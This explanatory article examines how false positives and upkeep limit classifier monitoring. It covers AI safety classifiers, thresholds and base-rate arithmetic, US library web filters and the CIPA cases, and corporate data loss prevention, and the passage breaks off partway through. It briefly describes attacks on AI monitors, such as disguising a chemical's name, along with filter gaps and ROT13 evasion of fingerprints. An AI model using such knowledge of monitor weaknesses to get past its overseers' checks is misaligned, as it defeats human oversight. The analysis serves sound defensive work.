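# How false positives and upkeep limit classifier monitoring of AI systems

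## What a classifier monitor does and what its mistakes cost

Classifier monitoring is the automatic screening of what people send to an AI system and what it answers. A classifier is a program that scores how likely a piece of content is to belong to a given class, such as "asks for help with a weapon". The companies that run AI models use classifiers to catch requests for help with weapons or computer break-ins, and other companies use them to stop their staff from pasting confidential data into those models. The practice is older than chatbots. American libraries and schools began to filter the web in the 1990s, and video platforms and social networks later screened uploads and posts in much the same way. In all of these settings, the filters flag harmless content by mistake, and people have to keep correcting and rebuilding them as the content changes.

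### One exchange, from message to decision

Suppose a pharmacology student asks a chatbot how doctors treat nerve agent poisoning. A classifier gives the question a score of 0.4. The operator has set it to flag content that scores above a threshold of 0.7, so the question goes through to the model. A second classifier scores the answer as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair like this built at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The output classifier makes a new prediction at every token (a word or a piece of one), and the system cuts the answer off once a score passes the threshold. If the student's answer gets as far as the chemistry of the poison, the score might reach 0.75 and the answer would stop halfway. This would be a false positive, because the classifier flagged harmless content. When a classifier lets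 harmful content through, the error is called a miss.

Some answers look harmless unless they are read alongside the question, for instance when a user has told the model to call a chemical by the name of a food flavouring. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that judges the user's input and the model's answer together.

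The operator decides separately what to do after a flag. It can block the exchange, show a warning, write a line in a log, or pass the exchange to a human reviewer. It can also use a fallback, which means sending the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a fallback in which the model Opus 5 takes over biology questions that the filter on the stronger Claude Fable 5 has flagged. A block leaves the student without an answer, while she will never notice a log entry, which takes up staff time only when someone reads it. An operator that doesn't yet trust a classifier can begin with a shadow deployment, running it on real traffic and recording its flags without acting on them.

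A monitor can use more than one threshold. *SIRF* (2026) describes a risk-control model in commercial use that rescores the hits of a coarser model. It escalates the clearest bad cases, releases the clearest good ones and leaves the rest under the original control. It automatically escalates only about 10% of the hits, which gives an idea of how much of a real queue falls between the clear cases.

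Some false positives are deliberate. Operators block some content that is probably harmless, called a safety margin, to let less of the harmful content through. Anthropic set a very wide safety margin around biology when it launched Fable 5.

### What the operator chooses to cover

Coverage is the range of things an operator applies the monitor to, and it can be limited by topic. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes blocking classifiers that cover only certain routes to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with other safeguards for the rest of the model's traffic. The operator also decides whether to screen inputs, outputs or both, and in which products, such as a chat application, a coding tool or the programming interface that business customers use. Language matters too, because a classifier trained mostly on English may do worse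 in Finnish. Sharma and colleagues translated some of their training examples for a similar reason.

Anthropic lets some customers work without the blocking classifiers after its staff have manually checked that the organisation is legitimate, follows its policies and keeps its information secure. This kind of programme, called verified access, relaxes the filters for users whose identity and purpose the operator has checked.

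A classifier that blocks answers in real time has to be fast and use little compute. The same safeguards report describes pairing it with offline classifiers that read exchanges afterwards. Offline classifiers can be more accurate because no user is waiting for them, but they run after the user has received the answer.

As any of these dimensions grows, the classifier checks more harmless content that it could wrongly flag. How much this matters depends on arithmetic that surprises most people at first.

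### The arithmetic of rare harm

A hypothetical service handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 10 are truly harmful. The base rate, the share of all exchanges that are harmful, is therefore 1 in 100,000. The service uses a classifier that is very good on paper. Its recall, the share of harmful exchanges it flags, is 90%, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless exchanges it flags, is 0.1%.

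Of the day's million exchanges, 10 are harmful, and the classifier catches 9 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless ones, or about 1,000. Its precision, the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, is therefore 9 out of 1,009, or about 0.9%. If a reviewer needs three minutes for each flag, reading the day's flags takes about 50 hours, which is a full day's work for six or seven people.

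In general, with base rate $b$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b \times \text{recall}}{b \times \text{recall} + (1-b) \times \text{false positive rate}}$$

When $b$ is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Perfect recall would lift precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Precision here depends almost entirely on the false positive rate, as the same example shows with recall held at 90%.

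| False positive rate | False positives a day | Precision | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.09% | 500 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% | 50 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8% | 5.5 hours |
| 0.001% | 10 | 47% | 1 hour |

Assuming that recall stays fixed is optimistic, because the usual way to get fewer false positives from a given classifier is to raise its threshold, which lets more harm through.

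Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a useless guide here. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out that a model can be 99% accurate and detect none of the rare cases. In the example above, a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.999% of the time, compared with about 99.9% for the real classifier.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) is the classic treatment from computer security. It applies the arithmetic to programs that search a computer network's logs for signs of a break-in. (The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare its target is.) Axelsson imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion,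 with a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 only 66% of alarms would be true. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the figure is 58%, so recall makes little difference here either. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms are true. Axelsson treats ten records as one event, so that rate produces about 100 false alarms a day against two real intrusions.

Axelsson argues that security officers learn to ignore a detector that is nearly always wrong, even when there are few enough alarms to investigate, as with the hundred here. He admits that his evidence is thin. He found no experiments on people watching for intrusions, so he borrowed from studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, where operators seemed to stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings were false. A reviewer whose whole job is to read flags may stay attentive longer than a plant operator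 with other things to do. But someone who has cleared a hundred harmless exchanges in a row will probably read the next one less carefully.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the system pointless. It proposes policies based on waiting times rather than a response to each signal as it arrives.

All of this depends on harm being rare, and how rare it is depends on what the operator counts as harm. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict misconduct by AI agents, puts malicious queries at roughly 8% of what people send to deployed chatbots, but offers this number only as the closest available proxy for misconduct by the models themselves. Out of every hundred queries at that rate, a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate would flag about 7 malicious ones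 and 9 harmless ones, for a precision of 44%. The better classifier from the example, with a 0.1% false positive rate, would have a precision of about 99% on the same traffic, compared with 0.9% at a base rate of 1 in 100,000. An operator therefore learns very little from a vendor's precision figure without knowing what traffic it came from.

### How false positives add up

Users can notice even a 0.1% false positive rate, because operators usually run several classifiers over conversations with more than one message, and each check is another chance for a false positive.

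Suppose an operator runs ten classifiers, one per topic, each with a false positive rate of 0.1% per exchange, and acts if any of them fires. If their errors are independent, the chance that a harmless exchange sets off at least one is $1 - 0.999^{10}$, or about 1%. The chance of an interruption also grows with session length. For a single classifier and a harmless session of 20 exchanges, it is $1 - 0.999^{20}$, or about 2%. Ten classifiers would interrupt about 18% of such sessions, even though each one wrongly flags only one harmless exchange in a thousand.

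Real errors are not independent, though. If all ten classifiers wrongly flag exactly the same sentences, their combined false positive rate stays at 0.1%, so the actual rate for ten such classifiers lies somewhere between 0.1% and 1%. But classifiers that make the same mistakes also tend to miss the same harm, and then the tenth adds little protection. Cunningham and colleagues found some overlap of this kind. The scores of two classifiers made by fine-tuning language models agreed more closely than the scores of one such classifier and a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the internal activations of the AI model it guards. They measured this on attacks, so it is better evidence of shared misses than of shared false positives.

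Correlation between false flags concentrates them in fewer sessions. At a false positive rate of 0.1% per exchange, a session of twenty exchanges produces 0.02 false flags on average, whether or not the errors are correlated. If the flags come in groups of five, only 0.4% of harmless sessions are interrupted instead of 2%, but each of those is interrupted five times. The pharmacology student is likely to be flagged repeatedly because her next question is also about poisons. The product can therefore be nearly unusable for toxicologists or security engineers even when the average rate looks acceptable.

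Merging several detectors into one score also doesn't guarantee fewer false alarms. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) found that a combined detector of AI-generated images had 9.4 times the false positive rate of a single detector. If 1% of the images were synthetic, precision would be 57% for the single detector and 13% for the combination. A cascade does reduce false positives. In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute screens everything and passes only suspicious items to one that uses more, which can clear harmless exchanges that the first one flagged.

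### Where to put the threshold

Decision theory has a standard answer to the question of how suspicious is suspicious enough. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, derive it in a few lines. Let $p$ be the probability that an exchange is harmful, $C_{FP}$ the cost of a false positive and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the exchange costs $(1-p) \times C_{FP}$ on average, because the flag is a mistake only if the exchange is harmless. Letting it through costs $p \times C_{FN}$. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

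$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

Costs can include wasted time and the severity of an illness as well as money, as Elkan (2001) notes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Elkan adds that it can be rational to act on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment even when it is most likely legitimate.

If wrongly blocking a message does one unit of harm and missing an insult does three, the threshold for an insult filter is 1/(1+3), so it should block a message that is more than 25% likely to be an insult. If missing a message about a mass-casualty weapon does as much harm as wrongly blocking a million messages, the threshold falls to about one in a million. Nearly everything the filter blocks at that threshold will be harmless, which is the right outcome under this rule.

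Applied literally, the rule blocks more than any operator would. In the service with 1,000,000 exchanges a day and 10 harmful ones, the average exchange has a 10-in-a-million chance of being harmful, which is above the threshold even before a classifier scores it. The classifier from the example misses one harmful exchange a day, a loss of a million units, and its false positives add about 1,000 more. Blocking every exchange would result in a slightly smaller loss. Either the million-unit estimate for a miss is wrong, or the service should close, or the operator should block everything within the one dangerous topic and nothing outside it. Anthropic did something close to the last of these when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic.

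The formula's weak point is $C_{FN}$. Anthropic concedes in its safeguards report that nobody can yet make confident quantitative statements about the expected damage from AI-assisted weapons. The formula's threshold is only as good as the guess for $C_{FN}$, and two reasonable people whose guesses differ by a factor of a thousand will want thresholds that differ by about the same factor.

Another difficulty is that $p$ has to be a real probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. Developers commonly train on a set in which harmful examples are far more frequent than in actual use. Elkan shows how to correct a probability when the base rate changes. If half of the training examples were harmful and an exchange scores 0.9, the odds of harm are 9 to 1 in the training set. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the odds fall to about 9 to 100,000, a probability of about 0.009%. That is far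 below the threshold for insults but still well above the one for the weapon. Ling and Sheng note that when good probabilities aren't available, the classifier only needs to rank examples in the right order, since the developer can then search labelled examples for the cut-off with the lowest total cost.

The rule treats each exchange on its own and assumes that somebody can act on every flag, so even with good numbers, a shortage of reviewers can override it. Suppose the operator has three reviewers who can read a total of 480 flags a day. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, there are 1,009 flags a day, and reviewers who pick at random will find about four of the nine harmful exchanges among them. If the operator lowers the threshold until the classifier catches all ten harmful exchanges, at a false positive rate of 1%, there are about 10,010 flags. The same reviewers then find about one harmful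 exchange every two days, down from about four a day. Reading the highest-scoring flags first would reduce this loss, but the reviewers' hours would still limit how many harmful exchanges they find.

When a monitor blocks automatically, users' patience is the limiting resource. The formula counts every false positive equally, but a customer's third interruption in a week may be the one that makes her cancel. Sharma and colleagues list a low false positive rate among the conditions a safeguard must meet to be deployable, alongside acceptable cost and delay. Developers often choose the acceptable rate of false positives first. For most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how many attacks still got through.

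### Why a flag rate is not a false positive rate

The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly. An operator can read it off a counter, but to measure the false positive rate, somebody has to label which exchanges were harmless. Published figures therefore tend to be flag rates, which readers often mistake for false positive rates.

The two are related by

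$$\text{flag rate} = b \times \text{recall} + (1-b) \times \text{false positive rate}$$

The flag rate and the false positive rate can never differ by more than the base rate $b$, and they are close only when harmful exchanges are much rarer than false alarms. In the service with 10 harmful exchanges in a million, the flag rate is 0.1009% and the false positive rate is 0.1%, so confusing them does no harm. On traffic that is 8% malicious, the same classifier still has a false positive rate of 0.1%, but its flag rate is 7.3% and almost every flag is correct.

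Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system as a shadow deployment on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported a flag rate of 0.05%, which they define as the proportion of queries refused. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a computer chip for running language models, repeats the result as 0.05% of *harmless* queries. That is probably close to the truth, since few people ask Claude for help with weapons, but the measurement doesn't establish it because some of the flagged queries may have been harmful. If 2 queries in 10,000 had been harmful and the system had caught 90% of them, the false positive rate would have been about 0.03%.

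A false positive rate also depends on the harmless content used to measure it. Cunningham and colleagues set their linear probe and their larger classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat, yet the probe flagged more of the benign scientific requests. The WildChat rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a chemist's harmless requests would be flagged.

### What upkeep consists of

All of these rates change over time, so a classifier needs upkeep, the continuing work of relabelling, retuning, retraining and testing it after launch. Reviewers label fresh samples so that the operator knows the current error rates, and engineers move the threshold when the base rate or the consequences of a mistake change. Policies change too. To narrow Fable 5's biology filter, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define allowed and blocked content, consulted experts inside and outside the company, made new training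 data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still fired on dangerous requests. This took several weeks. Attackers also create work. Under its 2025 safeguards plan, Anthropic pays outsiders up to $26,000 for a way around the filters, hires firms to watch forums and black markets for others, and expects to fix a newly found weakness in one to ten days if an adjustment is enough, or in weeks to months if the design is at fault. One of its methods is to generate synthetic attacks that resemble the one it found and train a new classifier on them. Replacing the AI model also creates work, because a linear probe reads the activations of one particular model and the new model needs a new probe. Upkeep must also deal with drift, a change in traffic or in the guarded model that makes a classifier less accurate than when its developers tuned it. Drift can happen without an attacker. For example,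 a poisoning case in the news could lead thousands of curious, harmless people to ask the pharmacology student's question.

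## Web filters in American libraries and schools

SurfWatch, the first widely available program for blocking sexual material on the internet, went on sale in May 1995. It blocked a list of sites and screened newsgroups, the discussion boards of the time. Its makers designed it for parents, teachers and employers. By 2001 several companies were selling similar filters to public libraries and schools, and much of their work went into the lists of sites to block.

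The best public account of that work comes from a lawsuit over library filters, *American Library Association, Inc. v. United States*, in which three federal judges heard 20 witnesses in an eight-day trial (Becker, 2002). When a library user asked for a web page, the filter looked up its address on a list of 200,000 to 600,000 addresses. The vendor had sorted these into 30 to 40 categories, such as gambling, swimsuits and pornography, and the library chose which categories to block. If the address was in a blocked category, the user saw a notice instead of the page. A person or program at the vendor had already judged the page, perhaps years before, and the filter didn't examine it again when the user asked for it.

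### How the lists went wrong

Vendors found candidates for their lists by typing keywords into search engines, following links from directories of sexual sites and reading their customers' logs. Some then used programs to sort the pages by their text. The crudest programs look for strings of letters, which leads to what programmers call the Scunthorpe problem. In 1996, residents of that English town had trouble opening accounts with the internet provider AOL because its filter found an obscene word inside the town's name. Matching whole words prevents this mistake, but the websites of a breast cancer clinic and a pornographer still share some vocabulary. According to Becker, a program that blocks every page containing "sex" misses much less than one that looks for "free pictures of people having sex", but it also blocks far more harmless pages.

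Some vendors also had statistical classifiers, which learned from sorted examples how much weight to give each word. None of the vendors in the case used image recognition, so their searches could miss a page that had explicit photographs but no text.

Human reviewers checked much of what the programs found. One vendor queued 10,000 to 30,000 pages a day and left 97% or 98% of them to reviewers. Each vendor employed between eight and a few dozen reviewers. A staff of 30 working through 20,000 pages in an eight-hour day would have about 43 seconds per page. The web was growing by an estimated 1.5 million pages a day, so even 30,000 pages a day amounted to only 2% of that growth.

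To keep up, reviewers often judged a whole site by its front page. The vendor N2H2 filed all of Salon, a news and culture magazine, under "Sex, Profanity" because it ran a regular column about sex. Vendors also blocked IP addresses that many unrelated sites shared. They blocked translation services and Google's stored copies of web pages because users could reach forbidden pages through them. These shortcuts let a small staff cover more of the web but caused many more false positives.

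The lists also went out of date. Vendors gave priority to new pages and generally didn't recheck old ones unless asked. When a pornographic site closed, its numeric address could pass to a new owner, whose site would then be blocked too. The new owner might never find out, because vendors didn't usually notify the sites they blocked and kept the full lists as trade secrets. Anyone looking for mistakes had to test addresses one by one.

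Benjamin Edelman, a Harvard student who testified for the libraries, automated this in 2001 by running more than 500,000 addresses through four filters. He took the addresses from parts of Yahoo's web directory that had little to do with sex, such as its government section, and from related sites, so anything a filter blocked was probably a mistake. At least one filter blocked 6,777 of them, including the sites of an orphanage in Honduras, a fly-fishing outfitter in Alberta and a cancer centre in Louisiana, and a site about bad breath that all four filters blocked. Librarians and library students reviewed a random sample of 699 of the blocked addresses and judged 68% suitable for a public library.

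Edelman published his list of probable errors in October 2001, which gave the filter vendors free use of it, and repeated the test a few months later. The filter Cyber Patrol had stopped blocking nearly 93% of the addresses, and his records showed that an employee of its maker had visited his site. N2H2 was still blocking 55% of the addresses it had blocked before, and a fourth vendor, Websense, was still blocking 76%, though some of those blocks may have been correct.

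The government's expert, Cory Finnell, studied the logs of three libraries and found that between 5% and 15% of the blocked sites didn't fit the vendor's own category. These are shares of the blocked sites, so they imply a precision of 85% to 95% rather than a false positive rate of 5% to 15%. Precision was probably this high because library users looked for pornography fairly often. In Tacoma, Washington, users aged 11 to 15 alone set off 41% of the blocks in 2000. The judges thought Finnell's figures greatly understated the errors, partly because he counted each site once, no matter how many people the filter had blocked from it.

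Libraries paid little for filtering. Cyber Patrol charged $1,950 for 100 terminals in 2001, and the library system in Greenville, South Carolina, paid N2H2 $2,500 a year. Each vendor could spread the expense of maintaining one list over all its customers, while library users bore most of the harm from the filters' mistakes.

### What a stricter setting gained and cost

Edelman deliberately looked for mistakes, so his list doesn't show how often an ordinary user would encounter one. In *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2002, Richardson, Resnick and colleagues came closer to measuring this by imitating teenagers' searches. The researchers, from the University of Michigan and the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health policy organisation, ran 24 searches for health information and 6 for pornography.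 They sorted the results into 2,467 health sites, 516 pornographic sites and 1,004 others. Then they tested seven filters at two or three levels of strictness each. Six of the filters were common in schools and libraries, and one was made for home computers.

| Setting | Health sites blocked | Pornographic sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% (about 35) | 87% (about 449) |
| Moderate | 5% (about 123) | 90% (about 464) |
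| Most restrictive | 24% (about 592) | 91% (about 470) |

The percentages are averages across the filters, and the counts come from applying those percentages to the sites in the study. Going from the least to the most restrictive setting blocked about 21 more pornographic sites and 557 more health sites, or about 27 health sites for each pornographic one. Nearly all of the additional health sites were blocked in the step from the moderate setting to the strictest. The moderate setting blocked about six more health sites for each extra pornographic site, while the strictest then blocked another 80 or 90 for each, though this last figure is imprecise because the percentages are rounded. By the rule for setting thresholds, the strictest setting is better than the moderate one only if letting a teenager reach one pornographic site does as much harm as blocking 80 or more health sites. The study's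 sample also contained a lot of pornography, about one pornographic site for every five health sites. In a school where students seldom look for pornography, the filter would block even more health sites for each pornographic one.

Besides lowering the threshold for blocking, the stricter settings added topics such as nudity and violence, according to HealthDay, a medical news service. A filter can therefore block a health site even when it classifies the site correctly. Cyber Patrol, for instance, had a category called "Sex Education", and a school that switched it on would be choosing to block sex education sites. A teenager who wanted to know about contraception would still be blocked, but the remedy would be to choose different categories rather than to improve the classifier.

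The choice of filter mattered much less. At the least restrictive setting, the best product blocked 0.6% of health sites and the worst 2.3%. Richardson told HealthDay that bad spelling and badly organised web pages hindered access to health information far more than filters did at that setting. KFF's own summary, *See No Evil* (2002), likewise concluded that filters could block pornography without greatly impairing health searches as long as they weren't set to their strictest levels.

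Even at the least restrictive setting, the filters blocked about 10% of the health sites found in searches for some terms, such as "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay", compared with the average of 1.4%. According to The Advocate (2002), the blocked sites included a page on sexually transmitted diseases from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and one on birth control from the Food and Drug Administration. Like the pharmacology student asking about nerve agents, a teenager with questions about sex would be blocked far more often than the average suggests.

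### Who chose the settings

Before 2000, each library made its own decision about filtering. In 1996 the library in Westerville, Ohio, limited its children's computers to 2,000 to 3,000 sites that librarians had picked. It gave this up after three years because children could reach too few sites and because of technical problems. In Greenville, local newspapers reported in December 1999 that adults were using the library to look at pornography. The library's board tried privacy screens and recessed monitors, then removed the screens, moved the computers into the librarians' view and told staff to tap offenders on the shoulder. Many reference librarians who worked near the computers left. The board considered giving up internet access altogether, and finally made filtering mandatory.

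A survey cited in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. American Library Assn., Inc* (2003) found that by 2000 almost 17% of libraries had filters on at least some computers and 7% had them on all. Filters were more common in schools, 73% of which used them according to PBS (2002).

In December 2000 Congress passed the Children's Internet Protection Act, which made filtering a condition of federal money. Libraries that did not filter would lose discounts on internet access, worth $58.5 million in the year to June 2002, and grants from a programme of more than $149 million. A library that took the discount for even one computer had to filter all its computers, including those bought with its own money and those used only by staff.

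The law required libraries to block a fairly narrow set of material. It covered only images, and for adults only obscenity and child pornography. For minors it added images "harmful to minors", a standard that PBS described as set by local communities. No vendor offered a category that matched these definitions, so a library that wanted to comply had to switch on a broader one, such as "Nudity" or "Adult/Sexually Explicit". KHN's *Internet Filters Often Block Sex Education Sites, Study Says* noted that each school or library could choose its own level of filtering. The administrators who made that choice couldn't see the full lists of blocked sites, and Becker concluded that libraries "do not really know what they are blocking".

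A board member or school principal had good reason to choose a strict filter setting. Reporters had come to Greenville because of pornography on a library screen, but a teenager who couldn't find a page on contraception would probably tell nobody.

### Switching the filter off on request

The trial court struck down the library part of the law in May 2002, finding that any filter effective against pornography would also block a great deal of legal speech. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in June 2003 by six votes to three, though no single opinion had a majority. Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for four justices, compared filtering to a library's ordinary choice of which books to buy. Since librarians could not review the web page by page, he thought it reasonable for them to exclude whole categories. He answered the complaint about false positives by pointing to a clause that lets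 libraries disable the filter for adults "for bona fide research or other lawful purposes". The government's lawyer had assured the court that an adult could ask for this without giving a reason.

The two justices who supplied the remaining votes also relied on this clause. Justice Kennedy thought the challenge had little merit if librarians would switch off the filter without significant delay, but he left open the possibility of a new lawsuit if some library would not. Justice Breyer thought asking a librarian was no more burdensome than requesting a book from closed stacks.

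Justice Stevens objected that library users don't know what a filter is hiding, so they can't tell whether there is any point in asking to have it turned off. He compared the law to keeping much of a library in unmarked, locked rooms. This is a good reply to Breyer, because a reader who requests a book from closed stacks has usually found it in a catalogue, whereas the vendors' lists were secret. Justice Souter, joined by Justice Ginsburg, pointed out that under the law a library "may" disable the filter but doesn't have to. He would have upheld the law if adults could get an unfiltered computer by asking, so he disagreed with the majority largely about whether they could.

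The trial evidence favours the dissenters on this point. Some of the libraries took between a day and a week to unblock a site, and only Tacoma's let people ask anonymously. In Greenville, Finnell found 87 wrongly blocked sites in two weeks of August 2001, yet library users there had made only 28 requests to unblock anything since August 2000. The judges attributed this to embarrassment. Rehnquist replied that the Constitution doesn't guarantee access to information without embarrassment, which may be right as law. But a library can't judge its filter by the number of complaints if people are too embarrassed to make them, or if they simply try another site, as some may have done. Tacoma's head librarian checked his filter in a better way, by reading through the logs from time to time, unblocking sites that it had caught by mistake and adding ones that it had missed.

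The kind of lawsuit Kennedy had described came in 2006, when library users sued a library district in Washington State that refused to switch off its filter for adults. Resnick, who co-wrote the *JAMA* study, filed a declaration in support of the district. In 2010 the state's highest court found the policy reasonable and ruled that the state constitution, the only law it considered, did not require the library to grant an adult's request.

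Students had fewer ways than adults to get past a filter. The rules for the internet discount allowed staff to disable a filter only while an adult was using the computer, so a student could at most ask them to unblock a particular site. Emmalyn Rood, who had used a public library as a young teenager to read about gay and lesbian issues, testified that she would not have asked a librarian to turn off a filter so she could do so.

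## Data loss prevention in companies

Data loss prevention (DLP) software checks outgoing emails, uploads and file copies for a company's confidential content, such as customers' card numbers, patients' records or the plans for an unreleased product. Library filters, by contrast, check incoming pages. An employer chooses its DLP rules and can look at every match, so it can find mistakes far more easily than a library that depended on a vendor's secret list. Those mistakes also affect the employer more, because they interrupt the work of its own staff.

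### From specialist vendors to office suites

According to IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?*, most employees in the early 2000s worked in one office, and data could leave by only a few routes, such as email and USB drives. Start-ups sold software to watch those routes. One of them, Vontu, started in San Francisco in 2001 and had $29 million in sales in 2006. Its software searched a company's network for sensitive data and stopped people from taking it away on laptops or storage devices. Much of the demand came from new laws in American states that required companies to disclose data breaches.

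Larger security companies soon bought the specialists. In November 2007 Symantec agreed to pay $350 million for Vontu, about 12 times Vontu's sales the previous year. ABC News' *Symantec Buys Vontu* describes Symantec's plan to add the detection software to its antivirus program first, then to its archiving and backup products. Websense, one of the web filter vendors in Edelman's tests, had bought the DLP company Port Authority for $90 million earlier that year, according to eWeek's *Symantec Completes $350M Acquisition of Vontu*.

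DLP later also became a feature of ordinary office software. A Microsoft customer can now apply one policy to email in Exchange, files in SharePoint, chats in Teams and employees' computers. An administrator can widen the coverage by picking another location from a list, and by default the policy then applies to everyone and everything there. But somebody still has to read the extra matches, which now takes much more work than widening the coverage.

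The built-in tools haven't replaced other DLP products. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Data Loss Prevention and Data Security Survey Report* (2023) found that 72% of respondents to a 2022 survey used at least two DLP products. The Alliance is a non-profit industry body, and Netskope, which sells DLP, commissioned the survey. Difficulty of management and too many false positives were among the four most common complaints. Companies with two products usually have to keep two sets of policies consistent, and most of the 370 respondents in TechTarget's *DLP in the GenAI Era* reported trouble administering policies across their tools.

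### How the filters recognise confidential data

*Understanding and Selecting a DLP Solution* (Rich, 2007), a guide for buyers, compares a file's content to a letter and its context to the envelope. Context includes the sender, the recipient and the server the file came from. One early product judged files by context alone and missed any copy saved somewhere it didn't monitor. Most DLP products therefore inspect the content, which can take several steps, for instance when a spreadsheet is inside a Word document inside a zip archive.

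The most common way to judge the content is to look for patterns, such as 16 digits that could be a payment card number. The last digit of a card number is a check digit, which lets software catch typing errors with a rule called the Luhn checksum. The software works from right to left, doubling every second digit and subtracting 9 from any result above 9, then adds up all the digits. The number passes if the total ends in 0. For any first 15 digits, exactly one of the ten possible last digits passes, so a random 16-digit string has a one in ten chance of passing.

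Suppose a shop emails 50,000 order confirmations a day, each with a random 16-digit order number. About 5,000 of these numbers will pass the Luhn checksum, and the filter will falsely report them as leaked card numbers. At three minutes each, reviewing these reports would take 250 hours a day. If the shop's order system adds a Luhn check digit to each order number, all 50,000 will pass.

The usual remedy is to require context as well. Cisco's *Best Practices for the Data Loss Protection Policy* suggests counting a match only if a chosen keyword appears within ten terms of it. If 2% of the shop's confirmations have "Visa" or "expiry" near the order number, requiring one of those words cuts the false matches from 5,000 to 100 a day. Requiring "card" would help much less, since confirmations often mention how the customer paid.

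Cisco also suggests raising the number of matches a file needs before the filter acts, for example from one to ten. This stops the filter from flagging individual confirmations, but a spreadsheet of 200 order numbers contains about 20 that pass the checksum, so the filter would almost certainly still flag it. An employee could also send out nine real card numbers at a time without triggering the filter. If a company used both remedies together, the filter could also miss a customer list with names and addresses beside the card numbers. Only the first row or two may be within ten terms of the heading "Visa", so the file would never reach ten matches.

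A pattern needs little upkeep until the business changes. If the shop had used 12-digit order numbers and the sales department switched to 16 digits, the 5,000 false matches would start with the switch, without any change to the filter.

Keyword dictionaries cover subjects that have no fixed format. A policy against insider trading might count certain phrases and check how close together they are. Rich also mentions policies against sexual harassment, job hunting and running a private business from a work account. The vendor usually has to write such rules, which is expensive, and the company then has to adapt them to the way its staff write. The rules still produce many false positives and misses. An article on Symantec's user forum recommends running a new policy in monitoring mode first, collecting the words that mark its false positives, and adding them to a list of exceptions. The administrator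 then checks the word lists with a second policy and writes a third one that blocks.

A company that holds the confidential data in a database can avoid most of this guesswork by looking for exact matches. The filter then flags a card number only if it belongs to a customer, so it ignores an employee's own card when she buys something online. If the shop's database held 1,000,000 card numbers, a random order number that passes the checksum would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of matching one of them. With 5,000 such order numbers a day, the shop would get a false match about once in 500 years.

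Upkeep means keeping the filter's copy of the database current. If the company exports the data every night, the filter won't recognise a customer who signed up this morning. A live connection avoids the delay but can slow the database down. Exact matching also can't detect business plans or source code, because they aren't in any customer table.

Document fingerprints can protect specific documents, such as a business plan. The simplest kind is a hash, a short code that software computes from a file. It gives practically no false positives, but any edit changes the hash, so deleting one comma is enough to avoid detection. To recognise excerpts, the software hashes stretches of text that start at fixed intervals throughout the document. It does the same to outgoing messages and compares the codes, so an employee who pastes a single paragraph of the business plan into a chat can set off an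 alert.

But someone has to register each document first, and the system slows down if it holds too much text. Common sentences cause false positives. If the business plan contains the company's standard legal disclaimer, every other document with that disclaimer could match it. Fingerprints are also easy to evade. According to Rich, even ROT13 was enough to evade them, a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet.

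### Trained text classifiers

A trained classifier can flag a document that nobody has registered, because it detects similarity to its training examples. An engineering firm whose plans change every day could use one to flag anything that resembles the files in a certain folder. Rich warned that this method needs many examples and is prone to false positives and misses.

Hart, Manadhata and Johnson tried to reduce those errors in *Text Classification for Data Loss Prevention* (2011). A classifier trained only on a company's secret and public documents can misclassify text unrelated to the company, such as an employee's email about a holiday, because its training examples included nothing similar. They therefore added unrelated texts to the harmless examples. These then greatly outnumbered the secret ones, which made the classifier flag too few documents, so they adjusted its threshold to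 make it flag more. They tested the classifier on collections that included confidential documents published on WikiLeaks. It missed fewer than 3% of the secret documents, and fewer than 1% of its flags were wrong.

These are very good results, but the second figure depends on how many of the test documents were secret. If half were, the false positive rate would be about 1%. At that rate, in a company where one outgoing document in 1,000 is secret, about 9% of the classifier's flags would be right. The documents also came from public archives. A company's own confidential files may be harder to tell from its everyday paperwork, since the same people write both on the same subjects. And whenever the company starts a new project, somebody has to collect examples of the new secrets and retrain the classifier.

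### Rolling out a policy

Rich told buyers they would have to test products, because even the best engineer couldn't predict which would work best on their live content. Microsoft's *Understand DLP policy deployment and simulation mode* describes how to test by changing a policy's state, scope and action separately.

- **State:** The policy can be off, in simulation, in simulation with notices to users, or on.
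- **Scope:** The administrator chooses the locations, such as email or chat, and can include or exclude particular sites, users and groups.
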